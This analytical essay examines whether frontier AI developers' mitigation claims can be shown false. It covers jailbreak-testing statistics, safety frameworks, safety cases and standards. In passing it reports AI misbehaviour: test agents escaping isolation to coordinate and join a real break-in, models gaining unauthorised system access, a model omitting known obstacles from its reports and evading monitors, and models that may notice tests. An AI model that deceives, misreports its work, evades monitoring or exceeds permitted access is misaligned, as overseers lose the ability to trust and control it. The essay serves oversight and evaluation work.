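The loss falls to about 31 units if the new safeguards stop 90 percent of the harm, but only to about 276 if they stop 10 percent. In either case, the developer could announce that it had taken a precautionary approach and activated its strongest protections. To find out which case applies, someone has to attack the safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed.

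OpenAI needed safeguards for Astra because of how the model was classified. It strengthened the protections, tested the model against jailbreaks that earlier testers had found, and then ran new automated attacks. These tests are evidence about how well the safeguards work. OpenAI also limited access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities.

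In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic placed the model below the CB-2 threshold despite its doubts and kept the existing safeguards. For hacking, it chose a "wider safety margin" and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work. For manipulation, testers measured how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range for Anthropic's "Tier 2" threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets.

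Both objections to the manipulation test are reasonable. Simulated voters may be easier to persuade than real ones. But under a precautionary rule, an inconclusive result near or above a threshold would count as crossing it until a better test showed otherwise. An inconclusive result could lead to either more protection or none, depending on the rule, so a developer that calls a result inconclusive should also say which rule it follows.

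### "Our strongest safeguards yet"

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with "a new standard for professional work" and better results at lower cost, while the system card is more sober. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical dangers. GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet".

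The claim that a new model has a developer's strongest safeguards yet compares them with earlier safeguards and does not measure the remaining risk. Suppose an older model would cause an expected loss of 100 units without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 90 percent of that, leaving 10. A newer, more capable model would cause an expected loss of 200 without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 94 percent, leaving 12. The developer's claim would be true, although the public would be slightly worse off.

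The same card gives reasons to suspect that some layers had not improved. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse during development and responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A stricter boundary may make up for the loss, but that is different from making a model harder to trick. Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests.

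In one outside test, one layer failed but the system as a whole held. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes the test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). From 26 October, OpenAI gave SecureBio's testers several versions of the model. The testers asked each version for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

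| Version tested | Response to the requests |
|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | Refused throughout the assessment |
| Early version, biological filters off | Rarely refused |
| Updated version, after SecureBio's warning | Refused every request |

A user would have noticed nothing wrong with the filters on. The weakness still mattered because the model's own refusals are the backup for requests that get past the filters. If the filters miss 5 percent of dangerous requests and the model refuses 90 percent of those, 0.5 percent succeed. If the model refuses almost none, nearly 5 percent succeed, about ten times as many.

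SecureBio reported in preliminary findings on 30 October that the model rarely refused requests without its filters, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. This is good evidence of mitigation, because an outsider found a specific fault and then checked the repair. But the evidence is narrow, because OpenAI knew which kind of request had failed, and a model can learn to refuse one kind while still answering another. A launch post that described this fault and its repair would have been more informative than the phrase "our strongest safeguards yet".

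### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Reuters reported that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was permitted to do.

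OpenAI gave up a planned product after a model failed its tests, while its competitors kept releasing theirs. That decision is better evidence that OpenAI enforces its standard than any statement in a launch post. If every model passes a company's tests, outsiders cannot tell whether the models are good or the tests are easy. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

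The public account says that the standard concerns alignment and that falling short can stop a release. The reported faults suggest what the standard covers, but the account describes the requirement only in general terms and gives no passing score that outsiders could apply to the next model. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had mentioned an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, but this may not be the test used for release.

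OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about equally well on most alignment tests. If its release standard stayed the same through the autumn, models at about that level meet it, and GPT-6.1 Astra probably fell below that level. The standard also seems to allow some decline in honesty, since GPT-6.2 Astra omitted known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI could replace these rough inferences by publishing the scores of all three models and the score it required.

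## Whether a claim of mitigation can be shown false

OpenAI has not published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach, so outsiders cannot check whether later models reached it. Many claims of mitigation have the same weakness. A claim is falsifiable, whether or not it is true, if someone has named in advance a possible observation that would count against it. "Our filter runs on every conversation" is falsifiable, because a log of one conversation without the filter would refute it. "We take a robust approach to safety" is not, because nobody has said what would not count as a robust approach.

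### From an installed filter to an acceptable risk

A developer can make several claims about the same filter. The table lists four of them, starting with the easiest to refute.

| Claim | What would count against it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| "A filter is installed" | A period or a product in which the filter was off | Logs or settings |
| "The filter blocks 99% of a stated test set" | A rerun with a clearly lower score | The test set and access to the system |
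| "Misuse is less likely" | More successful misuse than there would have been without the filter | A count of misuse, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise |
| "Residual risk is acceptable" | A risk above the company's stated tolerance | An estimate of the whole risk, and a stated tolerance |

Even the simplest of these claims can turn out to be wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that the company had missed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Comparing the classifiers' logs with the traffic they were meant to cover could probably have revealed the gap much sooner.

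The claim about a test set is nearly as easy to check if the developer names the set. If the mitigation blocks 985 of 1,000 prompts in a rerun instead of the claimed 990, the difference may be chance, but if it blocks only 900, the claim is false. When the developer keeps the set secret, it can answer any bad result by saying the outsider used the wrong prompts.

"Misuse is less likely" is much harder to test, because it depends on what people would have done without the filter. Suppose police link two attacks to a model in the year before the filter and three in the year after. The claim could still be true if the number of users doubled, or if the police got better at tracing attacks. A developer could test the claim by switching the filter off for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups. That might be tolerable for spam, but not for biological weapons.

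Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on all these unknowns and on the company's risk tolerance. A company that has set no limit can respond to evidence of a larger risk by accepting the larger risk.

People care about injuries, but a log of filter settings is only indirect evidence about them. To infer from the log that a filter prevented injuries, a developer has to make assumptions about requests nobody tested, users nobody can see and events that did not happen. The developer can avoid these assumptions by claiming less, but a weaker claim gives the public less reassurance.

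### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a developer claims that its filter lets through fewer than one dangerous request in a thousand. A tester picks requests at random from the kind the claim covers, tries them and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, then

chance of no failures in *n* tests = (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. At any higher rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. For small rates, the bound is about 3 divided by *n*.

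| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. This is easy when a program can run and grade them. But if an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 tests take 500 hours, and 30,000 take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

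One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent, and the tester would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1. Refuting a claim can take far fewer tests. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of three or more failures in 300 tests would be less than half a percent, so a tester who saw three would have good reason to reject the developer's figure.

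The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards, so even 30,000 clean results would show only how it behaves when tested. This was METR's main disagreement in March with Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). Anthropic now lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

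### Attackers who learn from one another

The formula fails when tests are not independent. If a tester's 3,000 prompts consist of 30 jailbreak methods, each reworded 100 times, and all the rewordings of a method succeed or fail together, the tester has made only 30 independent observations. If none of the methods works, the upper bound is about 10 percent of methods, compared with 0.1 percent for 3,000 independent prompts.

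Attackers cause a similar problem after release. If 1,000 people try to get past a filter one after another, each with a 0.1 percent chance of discovering a way through, and they keep their discoveries to themselves, the developer should expect one success. If the first person to succeed instead publishes the method, it works half the time for everyone who follows, and the developer never blocks it, the expected number rises to about 184. Either way, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody gets through, so 1,000 failed attempts would not show which situation the developer was in.

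A determined attacker also searches for a request that works instead of choosing requests at random. The relevant measure is therefore the effort needed to find a weakness, as in Anthropic's count of discoveries per thousand queries. But even that figure depends on the searchers' skill and on what they could gain by succeeding.

### A year without a catastrophe

Developers and their critics both sometimes point to the fact that no AI catastrophe has happened, or to the possibility that one still might. Neither observation settles much. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of a quiet year is 99 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent, it is 99.9 percent. Then

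support for the lower risk from one quiet year = 0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009.

Someone who starts out thinking the two figures equally likely should give the lower one a probability of 50.2 percent after a year without an incident. Reaching 95 percent would take about 325 such years, with the risk unchanged throughout. Developers replace their models every few months, so the count would never get close to that. A critic's claim that the yearly risk is 1 percent would be just as hard to refute.

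Smaller incidents are more useful evidence because there are more of them. Suppose 50 near misses precede each catastrophe, on average. A yearly catastrophe risk of 1 percent would then produce a near miss about every two years, while a risk of 0.1 percent would produce one about every 20 years. Six or seven years without a near miss would raise the same person's confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 95 percent. The ratio of 50 is a guess, and the method works only if somebody notices the near misses.

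### Sandboxes that leaked

Many people would count the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a near miss. The OpenAI agents involved were supposed to be working in isolation during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the break-in surprised OpenAI's officials.

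One outside connection is enough to refute the claim that agents in a test cannot reach the outside world. The break-in refuted it for this test and weakened any earlier risk estimate that assumed such isolation. It is much weaker evidence about the filters on OpenAI's public products, which guard against a different danger. The break-in also shows that a falsifiable claim can go untested until something goes wrong.

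The incident led Anthropic to look through its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. That set included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

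"No others found" is stronger evidence after the second search than after the first, but the search could still have missed some incidents. A search with only a 47 percent chance of finding each incident would find all four known ones about 5 percent of the time, so finding them does not show, on its own, that the search catches more than about half of such cases. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than the rest, because the people who designed the search knew what they looked like.

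Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that part of Anthropic's case for low risk is that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, yet the company noticed these incidents only when the events at OpenAI prompted a review. He asked whether Anthropic could be sure that it would notice next time. The question is fair, though outsiders can ask it mainly because Anthropic was willing to publish the incident it missed and explain why it missed it.

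### What twelve frameworks let a reader test

A safety framework could make a claim of mitigation easier to show false by stating in advance what would count as failure. In a study from the research group SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues looked for such statements, among other things. They scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria and published their reasons for all 780 scores. A score of 10 percent means a framework barely acknowledges the subject. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones.

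Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI came second with 33 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent, so companies could close some of the gaps by adopting what a competitor already does. The table shows that this would not close the gaps that matter most for falsifiability.

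| What a framework could contain | Result among the twelve |
|---|---|
| The most risk the company accepts, as a probability together with a severity | Nobody does this; the best score is 10% |
| A measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse | Nobody above 10% |
| Evidence that those safeguards meet their thresholds | Six companies share the best score, 25% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% for everyone |
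| Outside audits | G42 scores 90%, for annual audits of compliance |

Stelling and colleagues give "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of a measurable threshold. By the arithmetic above, a tester could support that claim with about 300 independent tests in which no jailbreak succeeded, or refute it with fewer if the filter were bad. xAI's limit of one in 20 restricted queries, which the company has since dropped, was roughly this type of threshold.

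Developers were somewhat more precise about when a model becomes dangerous. Four of the twelve scored above 10 percent for numerical capability thresholds. OpenAI, for instance, would consider one threshold for AI self-improvement crossed if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted several months. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check this. There was no comparably exact statement of how well safeguards must work once a model crosses a threshold.

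Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not what the companies do, so a careful company that writes little scores lower than a careless one that writes well. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

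SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 percent. This is an obvious conflict of interest, so G42's very high score for audits deserves a second look. But the conflict cannot explain the table's findings on tolerance and measurable safeguards, because the best scores there are so low that favouring one company would not have changed those findings.

The benchmark comes from earlier work that one of the researchers led, and draws on practices in aviation and nuclear power that took decades to develop. The researchers call it aspirational. Graders using other criteria rank the companies differently. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind far ahead. The study also gives Meta's score for risk analysis as 30 percent in the text but 27 percent in the table. Anthropic's score is for version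 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. The rankings are therefore less reliable than the finding that hardly anyone had published a numerical target for safeguards.

### Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk is low

A developer that cannot test its final conclusion can still break it into smaller claims and defend each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this at length for its conclusion that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

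By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic divides misalignment into forms it knows about and forms it does not, and divides the unknown forms by whether they would appear in many situations or only in some. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Eight claims support the company's estimates of these quantities. The table takes four of them and adds what could count against each.

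| Anthropic's claim | What could count against it | Why this might not come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model that reasons or acts in secret in a test | A model with the ability might hide it |
| Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely | The discovery of such misalignment | Testers would have to find what earlier tests missed |
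| Catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely to be mitigated" | Serious attempts that get past the monitors | There may be few attempts, or nobody may notice them |
| Threat modelling is sufficient | Serious harm by a route the company did not consider | Such events are rare |

This is much better than a bare statement that risk is low, because a critic can say which step is weak. But Anthropic's definition makes the critic's task harder, since under it "misaligned computation need not be observable". The phrase "likely to be mitigated" also covers a wide range of outcomes. Many readers would accept the word "likely" whether safeguards would prevent 70 percent of the harm or 95 percent, though six times as much harm remains in the first case.

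Multiplying the three quantities also works only if whoever estimates the last one takes the others into account. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a serious undetected fault, and that safeguards normally stop 90 percent of the harm from serious faults. The remaining risk would be equivalent to a 0.1 percent chance of the full harm. But if the safeguards depend on the same monitors that missed the fault, they might stop only 10 percent, and the figure would be 0.9 percent. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's claim that harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. He doubts that anybody would have prevented the effects of misalignment that had already escaped detection.

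He also objects to the list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model that undermines safety research or copies itself to outside computers. Anthropic knew the list when it designed its defences, so a good result on those eight routes is weak evidence about a ninth. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports his objection, because much of the damage seems to have been a side effect of what the agents were trying to do, while Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm.

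### What METR concluded

In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They did not have the wider access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and clarified a few points but kept its conclusions.

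Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. In the terms used for other risks, they thought the inherent risk was low, not that Anthropic had mitigated a high one. The rating could therefore become wrong with the next model, even if every safeguard kept working as before.

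Jurkovic and colleagues were much harsher about the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

That last doubt is the most serious, because a test is informative only if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. Suppose a method returns "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 percent of the time when it is high. A result of "low" should then raise an undecided reader's confidence that the risk is low from 50 to only about 58 percent. Following every step of the method correctly and documenting it in 186 pages would not raise that confidence any further.

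METR has reached similar verdicts on other parts of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. The claim relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

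By November METR had far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is of limited use for deciding when to act if a company and a well-informed reviewer can look at the same models and disagree about whether they have passed it.

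A claim is auditable when an outsider with defined access can check it by a defined procedure. The November work also shows how much depends on who the outsider is. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is a sensible reason, particularly for anyone who worries about a race, but members of the public then have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

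METR's agreement is still some evidence for the rating, because its researchers have publicly criticised Anthropic several times and are clearly willing to do so again. But they and Anthropic rely partly on the same kind of reassurance, that the models seem too limited and nothing terrible has happened. A better method might produce the same rating. Until somebody uses one, the rating is a reasonable judgement by informed people that has not been severely tested.

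### Why developers resist fixed numbers

Developers reasonably reply that a precise threshold set early may be wrong. OpenAI's release test from 2023 is one example. Anthropic provides another. Its best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A limit expressed as a score on those tests would now be useless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

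If the number is too strict, a company may hold back a harmless and useful model for months. If it is too lax, staff may stop looking for problems once they have met it. Developers may also tune a filter to the test behind the number, which raises the score without improving the protection. For the worst harms, a number may be impossible to check. If a company promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 0.1 percent, no realistic period without a catastrophe could confirm the claim.

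This last point is a good argument against false precision, but a company that states such a limit has to explain how it made its estimate, and critics can test its assumptions. The other points show that numbers need revising. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while the science is young, but they object that it leaves outsiders little to assess before a risk materialises.

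The timing of a change to a threshold matters as much as whether a company makes one. A change made before anyone knows how a new model will score may well be an improvement. The same change made after the model has crossed the old threshold may still be right, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is a correction or an excuse. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to reword a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on a real danger that their wording missed, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He still wants developers to honour a threshold even when they believe it should not count, because they are not bound by a commitment if they set it aside whenever it becomes inconvenient.

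xAI's early thresholds show how this can look from outside. A draft of its framework contained specific capability limits, and Grok 4 scored above them on tests of hacking ability. The final version, published in August 2025, left the limits out. They may have been badly chosen. But as Stelling and colleagues note about such revisions in general, observers who have no record of the changes and the reasons for them cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

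## Terms and records an auditor could check

Outsiders need fixed definitions and records they can inspect before they can check any claim of mitigation or a change like xAI's to its thresholds. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed ways to provide both.

### Words that companies use differently

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk. It finds that the frameworks and standards sometimes use the same words for different activities. In ISO's vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with the organisation's criteria to see whether action is needed. At an AI company, an "evaluation" is usually a test of what a model can do, which belongs to ISO's earlier step of risk analysis. A developer that has "evaluated"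 a risk may therefore have run a test without comparing the result with any limit.

Red-teaming causes similar confusion because some companies use it to discover new dangers, some to test safeguards, and some for both. If a red team spends a month looking for unknown dangers and finds none, readers learn little about how well a filter works.

ISO's risk criteria refer to consequences and likelihood, while the thresholds in the companies' frameworks mostly describe a model's abilities and leave the connection to risk implicit. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a "High" rating for biology means the same amount of risk as one for hacking. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to link thresholds to severity and likelihood, name the baseline when they measure marginal risk, and report how they know that a mitigation works.

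They also found gaps in the standards, which are often abstract and predate general-purpose models. The companies' frameworks include useful practices that general risk standards rarely mention, such as running quick tests that trigger deeper ones and releasing a model in stages, so both vocabularies are needed.

An auditor needs terms for a measure's effect as well as its type. The Frontier Model Forum's five types of mitigation are the industry's own common terms for type, and they make it easier to notice, for example, that a developer has four filters and no access checks. But a filter is classified the same way whether or not it works. GovAI's August 2026 report, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, similarly counts tests before release among five safeguard practices, although a test lowers risk only if the developer acts on the result.

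### Pairing two measurements

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way to connect a model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Most of them work at SaferAI, the group that produced the framework scores discussed earlier.

Their method starts with a risk tolerance and uses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for a risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a mitigation works, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops. The developer sets the thresholds in pairs, so that if the model's score reaches a certain level, the filter must stop a certain share of attacks. The developer must then use a risk model, which breaks the path to harm into steps and estimates each one, to show why the pair keeps the residual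 risk within the tolerance.

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a year, as in the invented example, and the developer tolerates 0.1 expected incidents. Then

share the filter must stop = 1 − 0.1 / (1,000 × chance of harm per unfiltered attempt).

| Model's score on hacking tasks | Chance of harm per unfiltered attempt | Expected incidents without a filter | Share the filter must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
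| 10% | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 1 | 90% |
| 80% | 0.004 | 4 | 97.5% |

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the best available filter stops 90 percent of attempts, a developer with this tolerance cannot go beyond a model that scores 50 percent. Campos and colleagues expect developers to face this situation often, because few mitigations exist for the most serious risks. A developer that cannot reach the required control level must pause development.

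The second column is the hardest to fill in, and Campos and colleagues suggest using structured surveys of experts. For example, a panel could judge which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Completing that task would then correspond to an estimated real-world risk, which most benchmark scores do not.

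If the panel underestimates the chance of harm, both indicators can pass while the risk is too high. Suppose the true chance of harm at a score of 50 percent is 0.003. A filter that stops 90 percent of attempts then leaves 0.3 expected incidents, three times the tolerance, but an auditor who checked only the two scores would find nothing wrong. The auditor therefore needs to see the risk model too.

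Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do, they want developers to state their own. One example tolerance they give is a chance of at most 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that limit, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would be about 65 percent. Many people would find that far too high, but they could not object to the limit if it were not written down.

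### Arguments that a system is safe

A pair of indicators would usually be part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and took "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable.

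Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- control measures would stop it from causing one;
- the model could cause one but can be trusted not to;
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Only some of these arguments involve mitigation. The argument that a model is too weak does not, and it was METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic's rating in October. Readers who are told only that a model "has a safety case" cannot tell which argument the developer made, or whether that argument depends on the safeguards.

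In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York criticise how AI researchers have adapted safety cases, which their field has studied for decades. Their main objection is that the AI versions concentrate on release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found no serious problem.

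Feakins and colleagues also found a published template that offers evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two. If a model fails 200 hacking tasks, someone still has to explain why those tasks resemble real attacks and why an attacker with better tools would fail too. Without such reasoning, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

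Their criticism of the release-day focus is convincing, but the engine comparison has limits. Engineers understand fairly well why a turbine blade holds, while developers know much less about why a trained network behaves as it does, so a record of design decisions supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about an engine. Long (2026), a doctoral student in the same York research community, points out another difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Safety engineers first define the system's boundary and operating conditions, and they usually consider intended use rather than attacks. But a general-purpose model must handle nearly anything people type, and for misuse the attacker is the main concern.

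OpenAI's September guidelines address part of the York criticism, because they require the argument before a training run continues and not only before a release. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

- someone other than the case's author writes a dissent report, which looks for holes and gives a separate view of the risk, and the training team has to answer it;
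- a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can stop the run;
- auditors get enough access to verify the case;
- the company keeps records of its agents' interactions in a form that nobody can alter;
- if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

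The dissent report is a good defence against paper safety because it gives someone the job of finding fault. It is weaker because the critic and the three reviewers all work for the company. The pause rule would be more useful to an auditor if each case listed in advance the findings that would trigger it. Otherwise, the company decides afterwards which findings count as invalidating.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that better procedures would be enough. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure to continue would produce confusing arguments and carry on "with a stamp of approval". Westover would prefer simpler restrictions for now, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. An auditor could check compliance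 from dates and usage logs. But the rule would limit the pace of development without showing whether a particular safeguard works, so developers would still need some way to support claims that a risk is mitigated.

### Standards in preparation

Formal standards could settle some of these questions, but they take time. ISO reviews its standards every five years, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and IEC's review periods range from three to twelve years. ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, dates from 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI cites as an influence on the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the management system a company uses to run its AI work. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 probably has orderly procedures, but that is only weak evidence that a particular filter lowers a particular risk.

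In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act, including one on risk management. Once the EU officially lists such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If the risk management standard required providers to justify the residual risk they accept in terms of injuries or violated rights, it would fill part of the gap left by Article 9, which lets most providers decide for themselves what risk is acceptable.

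In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would go further. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

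A common scale would let people compare one company's "High" with another's. Biosafety is an imperfect analogy, because a model can become more dangerous when somebody gives it better tools, while a stored virus sample stays much the same. Six months is very little time to agree on levels that companies have disputed for three years. A rough first version that agencies revised every year would probably still be better than none.

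### A minimum record

A record with ten entries could connect the single sentence that fits in a launch post to the full safety case, which may run to hundreds of pages.

| Entry | What the developer writes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The event, and how bad it must be to count | ISO/IEC; Campos and colleagues |
| People exposed | Who could suffer it, and how many they are | ISO/IEC |
| Baseline | What the developer compares the risk with | Ziosi and colleagues |
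| Likelihood or severity | Which of the two falls | ISO |
| Size of the change | An estimate with a range | Campos and colleagues for the estimate; Ziosi and colleagues for the uncertainty |
| Evidence | Tests, trials or counts, with results | Safety cases |
| Assumptions | Conditions under which the estimate holds | Safety cases; Long |
| Bearer of the remaining risk | Who suffers and who pays if harm occurs | Synthesis |
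| Expiry | The date or change that ends the claim | Synthesis |
| Withdrawal | The observation that would make the developer retract the claim | Synthesis |

The first seven entries come from existing standards and proposals, though their wording here is new. The last three are a synthesis, as is requiring all ten for every claim, but those three have precedents. NIST notes that residual risk falls on users and affected communities, and the record states who bears it and how much. Clymer and colleagues apply a safety case to a fixed "deployment window", which is close to an expiry date. The withdrawal entry resembles OpenAI's pause rule, except that it requires the developer to name beforehand the observation that would lead to withdrawal.

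A completed record would also show which meaning of "mitigated" a developer is using. If a contract makes customers pay for accidents, the developer could record who bears the risk but would have no change in likelihood or severity to report. It would have no such change to report for a monitor whose alerts nobody reads or a committee's decision to accept the danger.

When a record expires because of a new model, the developer will want to reuse the old evidence. Ziosi and colleagues explain that under ISO 14971, a medical-device manufacturer may use the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could lead to hazardous situations. The same rule would suit AI developers, who often release a new model within months of the last.

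### One vague claim, rewritten

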